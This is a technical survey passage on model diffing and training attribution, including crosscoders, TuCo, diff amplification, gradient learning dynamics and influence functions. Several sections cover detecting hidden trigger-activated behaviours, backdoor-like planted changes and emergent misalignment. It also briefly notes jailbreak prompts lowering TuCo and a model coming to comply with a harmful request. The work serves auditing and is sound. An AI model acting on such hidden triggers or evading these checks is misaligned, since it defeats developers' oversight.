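Δ_norm = ½ · (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖))

A latent's relative decoder norm difference is 1 when its decoder vector has zero length in the base model, 0 when it has zero length in the chat model, and 0.5 when the two lengths are equal. If the length is 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the value is 0.975. Researchers commonly call a latent chat-only if its value is above 0.9, base-only if it is below 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

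### Latents that only look new

The base model may have a concept even when bⱼ is short. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. By the relative norm difference, 3,176 latents were chat-only, but most of them reflected something the base model also had. The L1 penalty had made them look chat-only.

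Suppose both models represent a concept, but the base model does so more weakly. Training may shorten bⱼ to zero, because this lowers the penalty and makes the reconstruction only slightly less accurate. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but it ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other artefact, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. The penalty for one shared latent is f(‖b‖ + ‖c‖). Two latents that always fire together, one with only a chat direction and one with only a base direction, have the same total penalty, f‖c‖ + f‖b‖. The crosscoder may therefore split one concept into two latents that each seem exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

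Their test for both problems, latent scaling, asks how well a chat-only latent would explain the base model's activations if the crosscoder let it. They find the multiple β that fits best:

β_base = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β fⱼ(x) cⱼ − h_base(x)‖²

They fit β_chat the same way and take the ratio β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Fitting the latent separately to the base model's reconstruction error and to its reconstruction shows whether shrinkage or decoupling is responsible.

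The remedy is to drop the L1 penalty. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text, about 100 per token here, and sets the others to zero. Training no longer rewards shortening a direction for its own sake, and representing one concept with two latents uses two of the limited number that can be active. Most of the chat-only latents from this version passed the scaling test. They also had more effect. Adding the more chat-specific half of the top latents to the base model's activations, then running the result through the rest of the chat model, closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half.

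Many of these latents are easy to interpret. One fires when the user states something false, another fires on questions about the model's own feelings, and several fire on different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% fire mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation.

Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it captured. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in new situations. If it found a chat-only latent for praise, the developer still wouldn't know whether fine-tuning had created that concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that an earlier fix, which lowered the penalty on a small set of shared latents, left unexplained why the two models ended up with nearly the same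 number of exclusive latents.

One alternative is to train the sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) the objective for such a diff-SAE is

‖Δa − its reconstruction‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

where Δa is the activation difference. Nothing that the two models have in common enters into it. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that diff-SAEs found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did. The price is that subtraction makes sense only when both models use the same coordinates, as a base model and its fine-tuned descendant roughly do.

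A latent can also change because the text has changed. Stage-wise diffing, a method that researchers at Anthropic describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, further trains one sparse autoencoder on different combinations of the old or new model and the old or new data. Tracking the latents through these steps separates the effects of the model change and the data change more clearly than a crosscoder does, but it requires the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model.

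### A crosscoder for small changes

BatchTopK creates a difficulty of its own when fine-tuning has changed very little. Latents compete for a limited number of places, and those that help to reconstruct both models on every page of text will beat one that matters only when the subject is cake. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term to the objective that concerns only the difference. If Δ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, the extra term is

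L_Δ = ‖Δ − Σⱼ fⱼ (cⱼ − bⱼ)‖², summed over non-shared latents only

They reserve 20% of the latents for what the models share and exclude them from this sum, so the remaining 80% must account for the difference between the models. To make that difference larger, they have the base model write responses to 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model write responses to another 100,000, then run both models on all of them.

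The method found a latent that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten models tested. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents did so in six. In one of the ten, a cake model, a single latent accounted for most of the effect. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the researchers steered it along this latent. Steering could also make base models give harmful advice, which hints that fine-tuning on bad advice had made an existing tendency more active rather than creating a new one.

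A method for finding small differences might report ones that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a measure of relative length where 0.5 means equal, every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506. With real fine-tuning, the important latents were well separated from the rest.

Delta-Crosscoder and ADL scored about the same on false facts and emergent misalignment. Both had perfect scores on the guessing game, and ADL did better on the cat lover. ADL used an agent that could question the models, whereas the grader for Delta-Crosscoder was given only a latent's strongest examples and two steered responses. But Delta-Crosscoder's training mix included the fine-tuning data where it was available. ADL never used that data, though Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out of Delta-Crosscoder's mix makes no qualitative difference.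 Since the scores are similar, ADL is the better first choice because it requires no training. A crosscoder is worth training, on 200 million tokens, when a developer wants separate latents to inspect and steer. In the models with emergent misalignment, for example, Delta-Crosscoder separated harmful advice from a change in how readily the model refuses.

### Models with different architectures

Developers also replace one model with another of a different design. The two models then share no coordinate system, so one can't be subtracted from the other. A crosscoder can still compare them because it learns a separate direction for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use one for this, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents the work as a way to look for behaviours that no existing test covers.

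The dedicated feature crosscoder assigns each latent in advance to model A, model B, or both. A latent assigned only to A has no direction in model B, so training cannot make it shared. The training objective is the sum of the two models' reconstruction errors and an auxiliary term, with each model's activations reconstructed from its own latents and the shared ones. On synthetic data where the exclusive concepts were known, this design found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

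Because the design forces exclusivity, they needed an independent check that a latent was exclusive to one model. They trained a linear map from A's activations to B's, used it to convert a latent's direction from A to B, and steered each model with its version of the direction. A language model then rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent whose effect does not carry over to B scores 5.

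Researchers comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B found a latent exclusive to Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one exclusive to Llama for claims of American superiority. Both latents scored 5. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a latent in GPT-OSS for refusing requests on copyright grounds. After they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They had suspected the political differences beforehand, but not the difference in copyright refusals.

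Most latents in the exclusive sets, though, do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also vary between training runs. Over five runs with different seeds and set sizes, the broad party-line latent appeared every time, the American one four times, and narrower ones on subjects such as Taiwan two or three times. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidate differences, then confirming them with steering and other tests. They make no claim about where the differences came from. The method worked poorly in preliminary trials on a base model and its fine-tuned version, so it does not replace the tools above.

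A crosscoder can compare more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores each latent by each model's share of the latent's total length, corrected for the models' different widths. A crosscoder can also compare a series of checkpoints from one training run.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Reading tokens and latents takes interpretation. Diff Interpretation Tuning, from Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, has the fine-tuned model answer a question about itself in words. They make many fine-tuned versions M₁ … Mₙ of a model M, each with a known change, and write down the correct answer yᵢ to a question qᵢ such as "What topic were you trained on?" Then they train a single LoRA adapter A to minimise

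(1/n) Σᵢ loss of (Mᵢ with A added) on the answer yᵢ, given the question qᵢ

The adapter has to work on every Mᵢ, so it can't memorise one answer. If it has learned something general, adding it to a new fine-tuned version should produce a correct description.

In the main test, each version brought up one topic, such as American basketball, only when the prompt began with a particular code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others. On a scale from 1 to 5, its answers for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the same models directly and 1.38 for having another model guess from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did nearly as well when an invisible character replaced the code. In a second test, each version had been trained on 100 news stories about one event, and the adapter scored 4.22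 at supplying the headline.

Each adapter answers only the kind of question it was trained to answer. The adapter for topics scored 1.25 on news headlines, and the one for headlines scored 1.22 on topics. An adapter trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got none of 100 right on any of five models. To use the method on the flattering model, the developer would have to create thousands of fine-tuned versions with known changes in manner, and could ask only about changes of roughly that kind. The method makes more sense for a company that checks hundreds of similar fine-tuned models than for one investigating a single model.

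### Measuring the effect on one response

All these methods describe a change in the model as a whole. The developer may instead have one strange answer and want to know how much fine-tuning had to do with it. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, split the computation layer by layer. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to a running activation x. Let PTₗ be what the pretrained model's layer l would add, given the fine-tuned model's current activation, and let FTₗ be what the fine-tuned layer adds beyond that. The tuning contribution is

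TuCo = ‖Σₗ FTₗ‖ / (‖Σₗ PTₗ‖ + ‖Σₗ FTₗ‖)

measured at the last token of the prompt, with ‖·‖ as the sum of absolute values. If the fine-tuning parts add up to a vector of size 20 and the pretraining parts to one of size 80, TuCo is 0.2.

As a check, TuCo was compared between conversations of the kind used in fine-tuning and ordinary web text, where fine-tuning should matter less. The chance that a randomly chosen conversation had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen piece of web text (the AUC) was 0.89 or more for eight of nine models, and 0.63 for the ninth. TuCo also tends to be lower on prompts that get round a model's safety training. Multiplying every FTₗ by a factor α changes the model's behaviour. With α at 1.25, Llama 2 13B agreed with statements of Christian belief 24% more.

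TuCo can detect changes in earlier layers that a comparison of the two models' final outputs would miss. Calculating it requires both models' weights, and the result combines all the effects of fine-tuning into one number. A high TuCo on a flattering answer could therefore come from the praise, the format or anything else that fine-tuning affected. It would be more informative to compare TuCo on the same question with and without whatever seems to prompt the praise.

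### Exaggerating the difference

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers may never turn up in testing. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), make it more frequent by pushing each prediction further in the direction in which training had already moved it:

amplified logits = logits after + α · (logits after − logits before)

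The method samples the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If training raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.4%, setting α to 1 multiplies it by about four again, to 1.6%.

In one experiment, a small Llama model was fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About 1 in 10,000 of its answers to an unrelated question about a marriage was harmful. With α set to 0.3, 1 in 30 was harmful. This partly addresses the objection about narrow training, since 95% of the data was harmless, though all of it was still medical advice.

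Amplification can also reveal a problem early in training, so a team could stop a bad run before paying for the rest of it. An OLMo model that had always refused a certain harmful request complied in 1 of 100 attempts after reinforcement learning. After only 5% of that training, ordinary sampling produced no compliant responses in 50,000 attempts, while amplified sampling produced one in 25.

The right α varies a great deal. This last experiment used 20, but too large a value produces nonsense. Kocher and colleagues point out that some changes are so faint that, as α rises, the text becomes incoherent before they appear, so they count logit changes on fixed text instead. Amplified rates also don't show how often users will encounter the behaviour. Goodfire recommends the method only for discovery, so the developer still has to measure the rate in the unamplified model.

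### Checking one tool against another

Most of these methods come with their own test models and scores. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran several of them on the same models, all fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B to have a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They also compared weights directly. This method subtracts the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's, finds the directions that the change writes most strongly into the activations, and converts these into tokens with a lens that accounts for the later layers' effect.

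Diff Mining's plain comparison of logits did as well as any other method when the hidden behaviour had left a trace on ordinary text. When training had suppressed that trace, both Diff Mining and ADL largely failed. The best version of the weight comparison put a word for the behaviour among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, but other changes to the training made it fail without affecting ADL or Diff Mining. No method withstood both kinds of training change. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) also pairs a weight comparison, which keeps only the strongest direction of each weight change, with a logit comparison, which amplifies the differences.

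Some purposes don't require any of these methods. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that having a language model compare two models' outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and typically identified more abstract differences. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) lets an agent write its own prompts for both models. The agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added crisis-helpline numbers when refusing questions about weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user had mentioned self-harm. Comparing outputs doesn't show what changed inside the models.

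Planted behaviours can also mislead because fine-tuning can change a model in ways its makers didn't intend. Google DeepMind gave the same agent a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. The agent missed this entirely, but it reported that the model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to mention being an AI. Several of its findings seemed to be true on spot checks, yet a test that counts only the planted behaviour would have marked the agent wrong.

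To avoid mistaking the general effects of fine-tuning for a hidden behaviour, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each model with such a behaviour. The control used the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so the tools had picked up fine-tuning in general rather than the behaviour. For the flattering model, the matching control would be a second model fine-tuned on the same examples with the compliments deleted. If a latent separates both fine-tuned models from the original to the same degree, it has nothing to do with the compliments in the data.

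## Training on one example and measuring the effect

A developer can take a checkpoint, update it on a single suspect example, and measure how its other responses change. For the flattering model, the example might be one response that calls a user's poem wonderful, and the measurement might be the change in the log-probability of opening with a compliment on 1,000 other questions. The test takes very little compute compared with retraining, but it is hard to predict from one update the combined effect of the thousands or millions in a real training run.

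### The one-step rule

Let u be the response the model trains on, o the response the developer observes, and p(·) the model's probability for a response given its prompt. A step of gradient descent on the loss −log p(u) changes the weights by η∇log p(u), where η is the learning rate. For a small change in the weights, any quantity changes by about its own gradient times that change. Therefore

change in log p(o) ≈ η · ∇log p(o) · ∇log p(u)

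where the dot between the gradients is an inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. If they mostly point the same way, training on u makes o more likely. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, use this rule to study both what a model learns from new data and what it forgets.

A toy model shows how well the rule works. It has three equally likely words, and its only weights are their logits. The gradient of a word's log-probability is 1 − p for its own logit and −p for each of the others, where p is the probability of that logit's word. For the first word, the gradient is (0.667, −0.333, −0.333), and a step of size 1 adds these numbers to the logits.

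| | Change in log-probability, by the rule | True change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | +0.667 | +0.547 | 57.6% |
| Each other word | −0.333 | −0.453 | 21.2% |

The rule overestimates the probability of every word, predicting 64.9%, 23.9% and 23.9%, which add up to 113%. The error arises because the rule uses the gradient at the starting point, which changes as soon as the probabilities do. With a step of 0.1, the error falls from 0.12 to 0.001, because it shrinks with the square of the step. Ten steps of 0.1, with a new gradient each time, bring the first word to only 54.0%, because the gradient gets smaller with each step. The rule therefore predicts the effect of one small update well, but multiplying that prediction by the number of updates gives a poor estimate of their total effect.

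In a real model all prompts share the same weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect into three factors:

change in log p at prompt xₒ ≈ −η · A(xₒ) · K(xₒ, xᵤ) · G(xᵤ, yᵤ)

G is the model's current probabilities minus the target, so it gives the direction and strength of the push on the logits. K describes how much a push at the training prompt xᵤ also moves the logits at the observed prompt xₒ. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, which depend on each other because the probabilities must sum to one. In the toy model, K is the identity matrix.

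Part of K has a simple form. The last weight matrix turns the final activation h into logits, and its share of the change at a single token is

η · (gₒ · gᵤ) · (hₒ · hᵤ)

where g is the target minus the current probabilities. Through this matrix, learning spreads to predictions that involve the same tokens and similar activations. The earlier layers can also carry it between different tokens. When Ren and colleagues used these quantities to match English maths problems with their translations, including an estimate for the earlier layers raised accuracy from 44.5% to 60.0%.

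For some behaviours, the calculation can stop at the first token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) does this for refusals, because the first word of an answer largely determines whether the model refuses. The same shortcut might work for opening compliments.

### Why the better response can lose probability

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. The trained response became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of it, and even unrelated English sentences, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Early on, training on the target also raises the probability of similar responses. As the model learns the target, G shrinks and this effect weakens, while the target's growing probability keeps lowering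 that of all other responses. Random strings of words, which resemble nothing in the data, became less likely from the start.

The probability of answering a question with the correct answer to a different training question also kept rising. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with phrases or facts from another. In the same way, training on a compliment that suited one user's poem could make that compliment slightly more likely everywhere.

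DPO widened the gap between the better and worse responses, as it should, but both lost probability, and so did all the other responses in the probe set. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, a step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of the last token changes them to 89.0%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The rejected token had only one percentage point to lose, but the second token lost more than six, and the most likely token gained all the probability that the other three lost.

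They proved the effect for a simple classifier and then looked for it in language models. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of its target responses only from −130 to −90. The effect is worst when the rejected response is one the model is very unlikely to write, which often happens when the pairs come from other models, as they did for Olmo 3.

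As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned on both responses in each pair, so that the rejected one was no longer so unlikely, and then ran DPO as usual. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude preferred them in 60%.

If the flattery appeared during DPO, the better responses need not contain more praise than the worse ones. DPO may have strengthened an opening the model already favoured by pushing down unlikely responses. In that case, searching the preference data for praise would not reveal the cause, and removing the few better responses that contain praise would leave the cause in place.

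### Strong conflicts and weak ones

An update can also damage something the model did well. Ren and colleagues distinguish collision, in which a few updates conflict strongly with existing behaviour, from erosion, in which many weak conflicts add up. They detect likely collisions with the energy of an update on target token y:

E = 1 − 2p(y) + Σ p²

where the sum runs over all tokens. E is 0.67 for the toy model, and about 1.88 for a model that gives the target 1% and some other token 95%. Skipping updates with E above 1.5 protected general abilities when the learning rate was high, and changed the score on the maths task being learned by at most 2.6 points.

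Erosion happens when many examples each weaken a behaviour slightly. After fine-tuning on worked solutions to maths problems, models became less likely to answer multiple-choice questions with a bare letter. No single solution conflicts much with answering "B", but thousands of them begin with phrases like "To solve this", and each takes a little probability from the letters. Skipping high-energy updates made almost no difference to the total probability of the four letters. Giving the maths answers a different format from the multiple-choice answers largely protected the multiple-choice answers. A test on one example can catch a collision, but it may miss erosion because each example's effect is so small.

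### How one inserted text spreads

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how far the effect of training on a single text spreads. They had Gemini write 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to scrambled words, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text claims that people in hurricanes most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. In a separate run for each text, they replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with that text for 20 to 40 consecutive batches, while the model was learning to follow instructions or training further on Wikipedia. After training on the hurricane text, the model also gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water.

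Their priming score is the average, over such unrelated prompts on the same theme, of

p(keyword) after training / p(keyword) before training

The score is a ratio, so a value of 100 could mean a rise from 0.001% to 0.1%, which few users would notice. But Sun and colleagues confirmed that the models also wrote the keyword more often.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text before training. Texts tended to cause priming when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and caused hardly any when it was higher. This pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It emerged after just three presentations of the text, even when the model saw it only once every 20 batches.

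To test whether the surprise caused the spread, Sun and colleagues rewrote 48 of the worst texts, adding intermediate statements that led up to the keyword and made it less surprising. Median priming fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, and all three still learned the original text. Ordinary paraphrasing reduced priming less, so more varied wording alone does not explain the improvement. Sun and colleagues also discarded the largest 8% of weight changes in PaLM 2, which reduced median priming by 96% and left memory of the text largely intact.

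Nobody knows why either result holds. The one-step rule does not explain the threshold, because the push on the keyword's logit, 1 − p, is almost the same for a probability of 1 in 1,000 as for 1 in 100,000. The probability of a surprising text does have to rise more before the model has learned it, and priming grew along with memorisation in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. The experiment still gives good evidence that surprising text causes the spread.

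This suggests a check that takes little compute. Before fine-tuning, a developer could run the model over the new responses and flag words to which it assigns a probability below 1 in 1,000. The threshold comes from invented texts about colours, jobs, places and foods, so it may not apply to compliments.

### Reinforcement learning from one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. They filled a batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses to each copy. Each response scored 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if not. The training method, GRPO, raises the probability of responses that score above the average for their group of eight and lowers the probability of those that score below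 it.

Training on the best single problem, which was from geometry, raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave scores of 73.6% and 35.9%.

Training on another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, worked nearly as well, with scores of 72.8% and 35.0%. The problem was easy for the untrained model, which answered 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts. That is more exact than the 12.8 in the answer key. After fewer than 100 steps, the model was getting the problem right almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. By step 1,860, its reasoning on the sail problem had turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems were still readable and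 accurate.

By that step the model had trained on about 1.9 million of its own responses, which changed during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's decomposition to this kind of training and includes a score for identifying harmful tokens before the update.

### Did the problem teach a skill?

Much of the gain came from the model giving more answers in a form the scoring program could read. Before training, 60% of its MATH500 responses put an answer in the required box, and about 40% ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable answer on the 1,209 problems, right or wrong, the score reached 65.0%. Rewarding correct answers accounted for the remaining 8.6 points.

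Readable answers are not the same as unchanged reasoning, though. *Learning on the Job* (2025) gives a lower bound on the improvement in correctness itself:

improvement ≥ accuracy after − (accuracy before / share of readable answers before)

The bound assumes that an unreadable response is no more likely than a readable one to rest on correct reasoning. If boxed answers count as readable, Wang and colleagues' figures give a bound of 73.6 − 36.0/0.60 = 13.6 points. The same calculation gives 5.0 points for the run that rewarded only readable answers, so even that run seems to have done more than fix the format.

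Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability behind the improvement was already in the base model. Putting the sail problem in the prompt, with a solution the model had written itself, raised a larger Qwen model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the problem. Twenty steps of training with no reward, which only made the small model's output more varied, raised its score from 36.0% to 63.4%. Most of the other problems the team trained on individually also raised the score by about 30 points or more. A single problem contains so little mathematics that it is hard to see where most of the ability could have come from other than the base model.

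Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and it completed 21.2% of them word for word. It completed none of a set of invented-operation puzzles, yet training with random rewards still raised its score on them from 27.2% to 53.6%. So a model can make such gains without having memorised the test questions. Wu and colleagues argue that the gains depend on whether the model can already solve the task in some of its attempts. On unfamiliar logic puzzles, training on one example helped mainly with puzzles of the same type, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on many puzzles raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%.

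The wider argument often relies on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites work in which trained models score higher than their base models when k is small but lower when k is large, as one would expect if training only made existing solutions more frequent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) contrasts this with studies in which training raised pass@k substantially, which the researchers take as a sign of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the distribution of final outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Whether training adds new skills probably depends on the task, and Wu and colleagues' puzzles are a better test of this than mathematics on a model built for mathematics.

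The choice of problem still matters. A problem too hard for the model to solve added only 9 points. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a well-chosen maths problem also improves physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects works better still. But a result like this shows only that a problem is enough to produce the gain, not that it is necessary. Removing the geometry problem from the set of 1,209 would probably change very little, because so many of the others can produce the same gain.

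### From one update to a full training run

These experiments repeat a text far more than ordinary training does. Even Sun and colleagues' three spaced presentations add up to three-eighths of an update. That is about 1,500 times what a 1,000-token document contributes in Olmo 3's pretraining. Dividing the measured effect by 1,500 would not correct for this, because each repeat acts on a model that the earlier ones have already changed.

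The optimiser matters as well. Adam rescales each weight's step, so the rule becomes

change in log p(o) ≈ η · ∇log p(o) · P∇log p(u)

where P is a matrix of scaling factors that depends on earlier gradients. If a developer starts Adam with empty running averages, its first step moves almost every weight by about the learning rate, whether that weight's gradient is large or tiny. If the developer restores the saved averages, they carry momentum from earlier batches, and the model would move even without the new example. The remedy is to run two updates from the same weights and the same saved optimiser state, one with the example and one with a neutral text in its place, and compare the results.

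The result can also depend on how the weights are updated. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines examples whose correct label human annotators disagree about. The loss on these examples rose during LoRA training but rarely did when all the weights were trained. A quick test with a LoRA adapter may therefore mislead a team that fine-tunes the whole model.

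The choice of checkpoint also affects the result. Ren and colleagues trained a model on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text and found that later checkpoints were slower to learn mathematics, code and general question answering, but not biomedical text. Resetting the last weight matrix to its original values restored part of the lost speed. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that when later fine-tuning had undone a model's safety training, the model relearned it faster. So two models that behave alike can respond differently to training on the same example.

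To find out what an example did during the actual run, a developer needs checkpoints from around the time the model saw it. Even then, a one-step test leaves out all the training that followed. Some methods add up the gradient products over many checkpoints. Influence functions instead correct a single product using the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights.

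## Influence functions and methods that follow the training run

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. The developer of the flattering model could use it to score each of the two million examples without retraining.

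### Deriving the score

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss L over N examples. Now give one example z some extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

and let θ*(ε) be the weights that do this. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating by ε and then setting ε to zero gives

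H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

where H is the Hessian of the average loss. To get from the weights to a target quantity f, such as the log-probability of an opening compliment, multiply by the gradient of f:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive score means more weight on z raises f. The predicted change in f is the score times ε, where ε is −1/N for removing z and +1/N for adding a second copy. Papers differ on the sign of the score. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, leave out the minus sign because they estimate how much the loss on an answer rises when z is removed.

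Apart from H⁻¹, this is the inner product of gradients from the one-step rule. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss curves steeply along the first (second derivative 10) and gently along the second (0.1). If the example pushes both weights equally and f depends equally on both, the plain inner product gives each weight a contribution of 1. Dividing by the curvature changes these contributions to 0.1 and 10. One example can hardly move the first weight, because the rest of the training data holds it firmly in place, but it can move the second much further.

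### The mean of four numbers

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight θ, a loss of ½(θ − z)² and the training data 1, 2, 3 and 10. Training sets θ to the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is then 4 − 10 = −6, the Hessian is 1, and the target quantity is θ itself, so the 10 has an influence of +6. Removing the 10 corresponds to ε = −¼, so the formula predicts a change of 6 × (−¼) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 gives 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

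The error arises because the formula uses the slope at ε = 0 for the whole distance. The exact solution is

θ*(ε) = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε)

and its slope rises from 6 at ε = 0 to 10.7 at ε = −¼. The 10 pulls θ upwards, but it also supplies a quarter of the curvature that holds θ in place. Without it the curvature is ¾, and θ moves by 1.5/0.75 = 2.

When θ is a mean, removing k of N examples changes it by N/(N − k) times the predicted amount. The actual change is a third larger than predicted in this example, but only one part in a million larger when removing one example from a million. Removing half the data at once changes θ by twice the predicted amount, however large N is. The formula is therefore least accurate when a developer adds up the scores of a large group.

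### Why nobody inverts the Hessian

H has one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which take up about 98 exabytes at two bytes each, and the computation required to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. But the developer needs only the product H⁻¹∇f. Once they have this vector for a target quantity, scoring an example takes one gradient and one inner product.

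LiSSA, the solver that researchers have often used, approximates the product by repeating

r ← v + (I − α(G + λI)) r

where v is the gradient to be multiplied, I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant. The result, times α, approaches (G + λI)⁻¹v. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that each repetition costs at least as much as a gradient, that accurate results often take thousands, and that the whole procedure starts again for every new target quantity.

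G and λ are needed because a real network's Hessian can have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which makes the inverse meaningless. The Gauss-Newton Hessian G keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the weights, so its curvature is never negative. The damping λ adds a little curvature in every direction. In the two-weight example, a λ of 0.1 reduces the second contribution from 10 to 5 and barely changes the first, so the choice of λ can change the ranking.

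### Replacements for the inverse Hessian

Plain gradient similarity drops the Hessian and compares the two gradients, sometimes after scaling each to unit length or rescaling it as Adam would. It is the easiest method to run, but it treats directions in which the loss curves sharply the same as those in which it is nearly flat. When Grosse and colleagues used it on a model with 810 million weights, the top-ranked sequences had no noticeable relationship to the text they were supposed to explain.

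K-FAC keeps an approximate Hessian for each layer and ignores the curvature between layers. In a weight matrix, the gradient at one token is the product of the activations a that enter the layer and the gradient s at its output. If a and s vary independently of each other, the layer's block of G is approximately

G ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of ssᵀ

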